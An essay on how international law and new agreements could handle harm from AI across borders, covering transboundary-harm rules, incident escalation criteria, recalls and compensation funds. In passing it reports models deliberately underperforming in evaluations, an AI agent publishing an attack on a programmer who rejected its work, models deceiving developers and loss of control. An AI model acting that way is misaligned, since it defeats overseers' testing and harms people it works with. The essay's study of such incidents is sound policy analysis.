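Suppose a patient in Kenya dies because an American chatbot told her that treatment for her asthma attack could wait until morning. Kenya can fine the provider or block the chatbot. It might also argue that the United States should have tried harder to prevent such deaths. International law gives this argument only weak support, because the rules on harm to other countries developed from cases like the Trail smelter, where fumes from a Canadian plant drifted across the border and damaged land in Washington State.

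### The 2001 articles on transboundary harm

The International Law Commission (2001), a body of legal experts that works for the United Nations, set out these rules in a series of articles with a detailed commentary. The articles cover an activity if it meets four conditions:

- International law does not prohibit it.
- It takes place in a state's territory, or otherwise under that state's jurisdiction or control. The Commission calls this state the *state of origin*.
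- It carries a risk of significant harm to people, property or the environment in another state.
- The harm would result from the activity's physical consequences.

"Significant" harm has to be more than detectable but need not be serious. The risk can be a high chance of significant harm or a small chance of disaster.

The state of origin must take "all appropriate measures" to prevent the harm, or at least to minimise the risk. This is a duty of *due diligence*, which requires the state to act carefully but not to guarantee the result. A government that checks whether a chemical plant is dangerous and regulates it well has met the duty even if the plant explodes. The commentary gives the example of the Swiss company Sandoz, which polluted the Rhine in 1986. Switzerland acknowledged that it had not regulated its pharmaceutical industry carefully enough. Neighbouring states have a right to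 take part in managing the risk, but they can't veto the activity.

The articles are not a treaty. Pemmaraju (2023), in *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities*, recalls that the UN General Assembly took note of them, which is less than adopting them. As of July 2015, the United Nations' *Prevention of transboundary damage from hazardous activities* listed no UN treaty based on them. But some of their content binds states anyway. The Commission points out that the International Court of Justice confirmed in 1996 that the duty of prevention is part of international law, although the court was discussing damage to the environment.

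### Would bad medical advice count?

International law does not prohibit chatbots. The United States is the obvious state of origin because the provider develops and controls the model there. The state of origin is less clear if the answers come from a data centre in Ireland, since the Commission gives priority to the state where the activity physically takes place. If a Kenyan hospital runs an open-weight model on its own computers, the state of origin is arguably Kenya. The articles do not cover harm that stays in the state where the activity takes place.

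With a hosted model, the patient's death is clearly harm in another state. Under the articles, what matters is where the activity and the harm take place, not whether people in the second state use the product. Parallel harm from a foreign hosted model can therefore be "transboundary" in the Commission's sense, even though it isn't spillover.

The requirement of physical consequences makes the articles hard to apply to a chatbot. The Commission wanted a link that follows from a natural law, as when sulphur dioxide damages a crop whatever the farmer decides. A chatbot produces text, which harms the patient only if she believes it and stays at home. The Commission excluded consequences that flow from "an intervening policy decision". It was thinking of governments, but a patient's decision breaks the physical link in much the same way. In the commentary's example of a weapons stockpile, the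 articles cover the risk of an accidental explosion but not the risk that somebody uses the weapons in a war.

An attack carried out with a model fits better. Suppose a criminal group in country A uses a model to cut the power to a hospital in country B. The damage is physical, it reaches patients who never used the model, and A is clearly the state of origin of the attack. But the weapons example is still a problem, because somebody decided to attack. It is a bigger problem if B complains to the provider's home state, which is one step further from the damage.

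The articles apply most clearly when there is no attacker. If a model that controls a chemical plant near a border opens the wrong valve and gas drifts into the next country, they apply much as they would have to the Trail smelter. The Commission chose not to list the activities the articles cover, partly because new technology would soon have made the list out of date.

### Does due diligence reach further?

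A lawyer for Kenya could reply that the 2001 articles are only one application of a broader duty of care between states. The Commission limited the articles to harm from physical consequences to keep its subject manageable, and did not conclude that states may ignore other kinds of harm.

Two older cases support this view. During the American Civil War, Britain failed to stop a shipyard from building the *Alabama*, a warship the Confederacy used against American merchant ships. In 1872, a tribunal held that Britain had not shown due diligence, although the harm depended on what the ship's crew chose to do. In the Corfu Channel case of 1949, the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible for damage to two British warships from mines in its waters, because Albania must have known about the mines and had given no warning. Britain had chosen to send the ships into those waters, much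 as a patient chooses to open a chatbot.

By this reasoning, the United States might have failed in a duty to Kenya if its own testers had found the asthma error and told nobody. The argument is much weaker if American officials did not know. It is also unclear which of Kenya's rights the advice would violate. Warships and mines threatened other states directly, but the chatbot's provider is a private company answering a private person, in a country that allows the service. The broader duty therefore better supports requiring a warning than requiring a repair.

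The two governments in the *Alabama* case also disagreed about how much care is enough. Britain proposed the care that governments "ordinarily employ in their domestic concerns", while the United States wanted diligence in proportion to what was at stake. According to the Commission, the tribunal seemed to prefer the American definition. The difference matters for faults that mostly hurt foreigners, such as one that appears only in Somali. A home state that treats everyone as it treats its own people could meet the British standard by doing nothing, but the American standard would require it to consider the larger harm abroad.

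### Four possible rules

Existing law requires so little that most useful duties would have to come from new rules. Four new rules are worth considering, and they solve different problems.

| Rule | Problem it solves | Harm it suits | Does it have to be binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident notification | One government knows about a fault and others don't | Both kinds | Mainly for home states |
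| Joint testing | Nobody pays to find a fault | Both kinds | Only for funding and access |
| Mutual recognition of recalls | Each country repeats the same investigation | Mostly parallel harm | Only if recalls take effect automatically |
| Pooled compensation | Victims can't collect money from a foreign provider | Both kinds | Yes |

### When should one country alert the others?

Nuclear law offers a model for notification. A convention adopted after the Chernobyl accident requires a state to notify the IAEA of any accident whose radiation could cross a border, however little damage it does at home. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, quoted in Just Security, compares the case for international agreement on AI to the management of nuclear risks. But the nuclear rule applies when radiation could cross a border, so a rule for shared models would need a different trigger, such as whether people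 in other countries use the same version of the model.

The most detailed proposal for AI is by Gomez, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*, a fuller version of the eight criteria that Gomez and Machado put forward. They started with 27 possible criteria, drawn from AI laws and from fields such as health, finance and aviation, and kept eight. Officials would take an incident through these questions in order:

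1. Did AI help to cause the incident? If not, no international response is needed.
2. Is this type of AI in scope? The proposal excludes none.
3. Has AI given expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon? Has someone stolen the weights of a dangerous model, or has a developer lost control of a system? Any of these leads to *escalation*, an international response, even before anyone is hurt.
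4. Does the incident share a cause with other recent ones? If so, officials assess them together.
5. Has it caused harm in either of the top two of five levels of severity? If so, escalate.
6. Has it caused confirmed harm in two or more countries, or is it spreading in a way that requires action abroad? If so, escalate.
7. Has it done irreversible harm that has consequences for other countries? If so, escalate.
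8. Was it a near miss that could have been severe, caused by a weakness that other systems may share? If so, send an *alert*, which offers information or help.

Gomez and colleagues tried the criteria on ten real incidents and on variations of them. Under the criteria, five of the ten warranted escalation, including the Grok images, a spying campaign that used Anthropic's Claude Code, and psychological harm to chatbot users. Two warranted an alert, including one in which an AI agent published an attack on a programmer who had rejected its work. The other three warranted no international response, including an alleged plot to use the poison ricin in which nobody had confirmed that AI played a role.

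The third incident they dropped was the Israeli army's reported use of AI to choose targets. They excluded it because it was military, although their second question has no exclusions. They also chose the ten incidents and judged the results themselves, so the exercise helps show where the criteria are hard to apply, but it can't show how often the criteria would give the right answer.

It did reveal several gaps, some of them in existing laws. Many reporting rules apply only once harm is confirmed, but a developer may discover that a model's weights were stolen and never learn who was hurt as a result. Some legal terms, such as an infringement of laws that protect fundamental rights, are too vague to apply quickly. The severity scale also works badly for psychological harm. Gomez and colleagues are inconsistent about the Grok images. In one passage, they treat the images together as severe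 enough to require escalation. In the detailed results, they rate the images at only the middle level of severity and escalate them because of the number of countries involved.

Continuing harm is another problem for the cross-border test. OpenAI has estimated that about 500,000 people who use ChatGPT each week show possible signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking. Gomez and colleagues note that any model used worldwide that causes continuing psychological harm will always meet the test, so escalation would soon become meaningless. They recommend responding to unusual rises in the rate of harm, as banks do with fraud losses.

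### A dosing error, step by step

To see how the criteria apply to parallel harm, suppose an update makes a hosted chatbot tell parents to give twice the safe dose of a children's painkiller. Within 20 days, three children in each of twelve countries need hospital treatment. All of them recover.

AI helped cause the harm, though some parents may also have misread a label. Nobody has built a weapon, stolen the weights or lost control of the model. Officials assess all 36 cases together because they share a technical cause and occurred within 30 days, the limit Gomez and colleagues suggest for such causes. Each injury is probably at the middle level of severity, and officials could reasonably disagree about whether 36 of them count as severe. If they decide not, the incident still escalates because it has hurt people in at least two countries.

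Nobody has had to explain what an international response would achieve. If the provider had restored the old version on day 18, before officials looked at the case, a literal reading of the criterion would still require escalation, even though there would be nothing left to contain.

If Kenya were the only country to have confirmed cases, officials would have to judge whether its own block was enough to contain the fault. If they thought it was, they would send an alert, since the injuries are reversible. They would escalate if they thought the American provider had to act.

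A fault that causes harm more slowly might receive too little attention. If an error in the weights injured one child every six weeks, each time in a different country, the cases would fall outside the 30-day limit and officials would assess each one separately. Gomez and colleagues found a similar problem with a Russian influence campaign, where long gaps between incidents could prevent them from being treated as one series.

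Their explanation of why countries need to coordinate is better than their criterion. They argue that a severe incident is a domestic matter if one country can see all of it, establish who is responsible and contain it. An appendix describes common-mode failure accurately but treats it as an international matter whenever the shared source is global.

A better test for parallel harm would be whether another government needs to know about it or act on it. Other countries need to know about the dosing error while the faulty version is in use, so an alert makes sense as soon as one country confirms it. Escalation makes sense if the provider refuses to repair the model, or if hospitals in several countries need help.

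### Could governments warn one another within 48 hours?

Just Security proposes a permanent rapid response network among national AI safety institutes, including those of Britain, the United States, the EU and Japan, along with a Chinese counterpart. Members would be bound to exchange incident data within 24 to 48 hours "whenever an AI harm crosses borders". Separate agreements would oblige governments to respond to a warning as far as their own laws allow. According to Just Security, these agreements would resemble nuclear hotlines and could be working within months, without a new treaty body.

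The proposal draws on the Grok case, which involved both spillover and parallel harm. The proposal's wording clearly covers spillover, but it is uncertain whether a dosing error in twelve countries "crosses borders". The agreement would have to settle this, since otherwise a government could stay silent about a parallel failure without breaking its promise.

A voluntary exchange would probably work among user states, but a home state might want to protect its company's sales, so a binding duty is more useful for home states. The Rotterdam Convention already places a similar duty on countries that ban a chemical.

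Speed also depends on how soon developers tell governments. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident. New York's RAISE Act will give large developers 72 hours from 1 January 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). If California received a report on the last permitted day and the American institute passed it on 48 hours later, Kenya would hear about the incident after 17 days, or after five days under New York's deadline.

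The dosing error might not be in the report. Gomez and colleagues explain that SB 53 covers the theft of weights or a loss of control that leads to death or injury, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer. It also covers a catastrophic risk that becomes real, meaning a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. Sixty deaths from bad advice, one in each of sixty countries, would probably not count as a single incident, and the law does not provide for adding them together. SB 53 therefore mainly suits dangers that could cross borders, such as cyberattacks. New York's law also concerns critical safety incidents and seems to have a similar focus.

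The EU's rules fit both kinds of harm. Under the AI Act and its code of practice, providers of the most powerful general-purpose models report serious incidents to the AI Office. A single death, or serious harm to one person's health, can count if a model causes it directly or indirectly. The code allows a provider to report a death when it only suspects a link. But it is quite possible that neither the provider nor the hospital will make the connection, because the provider sees only the conversation and the hospital sees only the patient.

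The OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries, is working on common definitions that distinguish an AI incident, which causes harm, from an AI hazard, which plausibly could. The definitions apply whether or not the harm crosses a border. Its monitoring system scans more than 150,000 news articles a day and takes one to four days to process an event. The system relies heavily on English-language news, so it could easily miss a dosing error that appeared only in Kiswahili newspapers. The OECD does not check whether the reports are true.

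The network of AI safety institutes could pass warnings between governments, but its published work so far has been about testing. Gomez and colleagues conclude that no developed system for AI incidents is mandatory, specific to AI and international all at once.

A useful warning would name the exact version of the model. Medicines regulators can trace an injury to a specific batch of a drug, but AI incident databases rarely record the model's version. In over a third of recent incidents, even the developer is unknown. Without this information, regulators in Kenya and Norway can't tell whether they are dealing with the same fault.

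### Joint tests

Tests that lead to a repair are a public good, so countries tend to pay for too few of them. A joint programme would help with both kinds of harm, since tests can reveal bad medical advice as well as weak safeguards. Its binding terms would be regular funding and a promise by home states not to block foreign testers. That promise would bar the White House from again asking companies to withhold new models from Britain's institute.

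Just Security also wants countries to recognise one another's safety assessments, using the OECD's AI principles, which more than 50 countries have adopted, as a common basis. It hopes this would stop companies from taking advantage of permissive countries. But if the common standard were weak, a provider could take its model to the most lenient assessor, and every other country would have to accept the result. Buyers of PIP implants across Europe relied on one German company's certificate in this way.

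Tests before release will also miss some faults. Gomez and colleagues cite research in which models deliberately underperformed in evaluations. They also recommend that officials rehearse with real types of incident before an emergency. In a joint rehearsal of the dosing error, governments might discover that nobody knows whom to call at the provider, a problem that would be easy to fix.

### Recognising another country's recall

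If Kenya proves that a chatbot recommends dangerous doses and orders a recall, Norway might repeat the whole investigation before ordering its own, and Norwegian children would stay at risk in the meantime.

In the simplest form of mutual recognition, a recall in one country would take effect in all of them. That would be fast, but it would also spread mistakes. Suppose a justified recall benefits a country by 3 units a week, and an unjustified one harms it by 6 because people lose a useful service. Automatic recognition is then worthwhile only if more than two-thirds of recalls are justified. If one regulator recalled a safe model by mistake, sixty countries would lose it at once, which would itself be a common-mode failure. Users everywhere experienced something like this when Fable 5 was shut down, although that resulted from one government's order, not an agreement.

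Countries may also have good reasons to choose different remedies. Where patients can easily phone a nurse, a warning on the screen may be enough. It would be more sensible for countries to accept each other's evidence but decide on their own remedies. Norway would treat Kenya's test results as if its own officials had produced them, unless the provider could show that they were wrong. Each government could write this into its own law without a treaty.

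Recognizing another country's recall matters more when a fault causes harm across borders. For example, an image tool recalled in Kenya might still let users in Norway make fake nudes from photos of Kenyans. If Norway recalled the tool too, its users would lose access while Kenya received much of the benefit, so a promise to follow Kenya's recall would need to be binding.

For an open-weight model, countries could at most agree to remove the faulty files from websites that offer them for download.

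### Pooled compensation

A Kenyan family might win a case against an American provider in a Kenyan court and still receive nothing if the provider has no money in Kenya and an American court refuses to enforce the judgment. The International Law Commission's later draft principles on compensation have the same scope as the 2001 articles, so they probably wouldn't cover bad advice either. A common fund could pay the family first and then recover the money from the provider on behalf of victims in every country.

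One precedent is the international funds that compensate victims of oil spills from tankers. Companies that receive oil by sea pay for these funds. But an oil spill rarely damages more than a few countries, whereas a faulty model can injure people in every member country at once, which makes it much harder for countries to insure one another.

If each of the fifty countries has a 2 percent chance per year of a serious failure that costs 100 units, and each pays 2 units a year into a fund, the fund collects 100 units a year. With independent models, one country a year claims 100 units on average, so the fund can usually pay once it has built up a modest reserve. With one shared model, there are no claims in 98 percent of years, but when the model fails, all fifty countries claim at once and the fund owes 5,000 units, or fifty years of contributions. If this happened after ten years without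 claims, the fund could pay only a fifth of what it owed.

Most of the money would therefore have to come from outside the countries that were hurt. Providers could pay a yearly charge based on how many people use their models, and the fund could buy insurance from investors who would lose little if a model failed. The agreement would have to bind each provider's home state to enforce the charge, because a provider that considers its model safe would rather not pay.

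Compensation can also conflict with notification. Under international aviation rules, the purpose of an accident investigation is to prevent further accidents, not to assign blame. Gomez and colleagues consider this principle essential for getting people to report problems. A provider that expects every report to become evidence in a claim from sixty countries may delay reporting until it is certain. The fund could reduce this conflict by paying victims without proof that the provider was careless and charging providers more if they report late.

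### The Paris Call and the UN appeal

The most recent international text partly covers notification and testing but leaves out recalls and compensation. On 9 November 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The companies included OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*). They promised to share alerts about serious incidents, to have ways of shutting models down, and to allow outside testing "where appropriate". The call sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, and the French safety group CeSIA said it is too weak.

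The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The two governments' absence matters most for alerts, because they are the most likely to learn early about a fault in a leading model. OpenAI and Anthropic could partly make up for this by warning other governments directly. Nobody has made a similar promise about Google's Gemini or Meta's Llama models.

Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) opens with the signers' "shared interest and common responsibility" in safe AI. In the same text, which the Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs published as *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), the signers say that advanced models "transcend national borders in their development, deployment and impact". Deployment across borders leads to parallel harm, while impact across borders could mean either parallel harm or harm that spreads from one country to another. The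 signers conclude that the risks are "inherently global" and that no state, company or international organisation can manage all of them alone. That is true of the risks taken together, but a country may be able to deal with some of them, such as bad medical advice, by itself.

Shared alerts are useful against both kinds of harm, so the weakness in this reasoning barely affects the call's most practical promise. Open Magazine's *Macron Sets Out Three AI Safety Priorities* reports that President Macron also made faster alerts a priority after talks with about 50 participants, along with independent public assessments of advanced models and accountability for developers. Because the call is voluntary, it should work best where signers gain by sharing information and worst where an alert would embarrass the company that sends it.

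Two weeks later, on 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). His appeal concerned AI risks in general, so it covers both spillover and parallel harm without separating them. A year could be enough to agree on a common format for warnings and a list of people to call, but it would almost certainly be too short to set up a binding compensation fund, because the tobacco convention took almost nine years to come into force.
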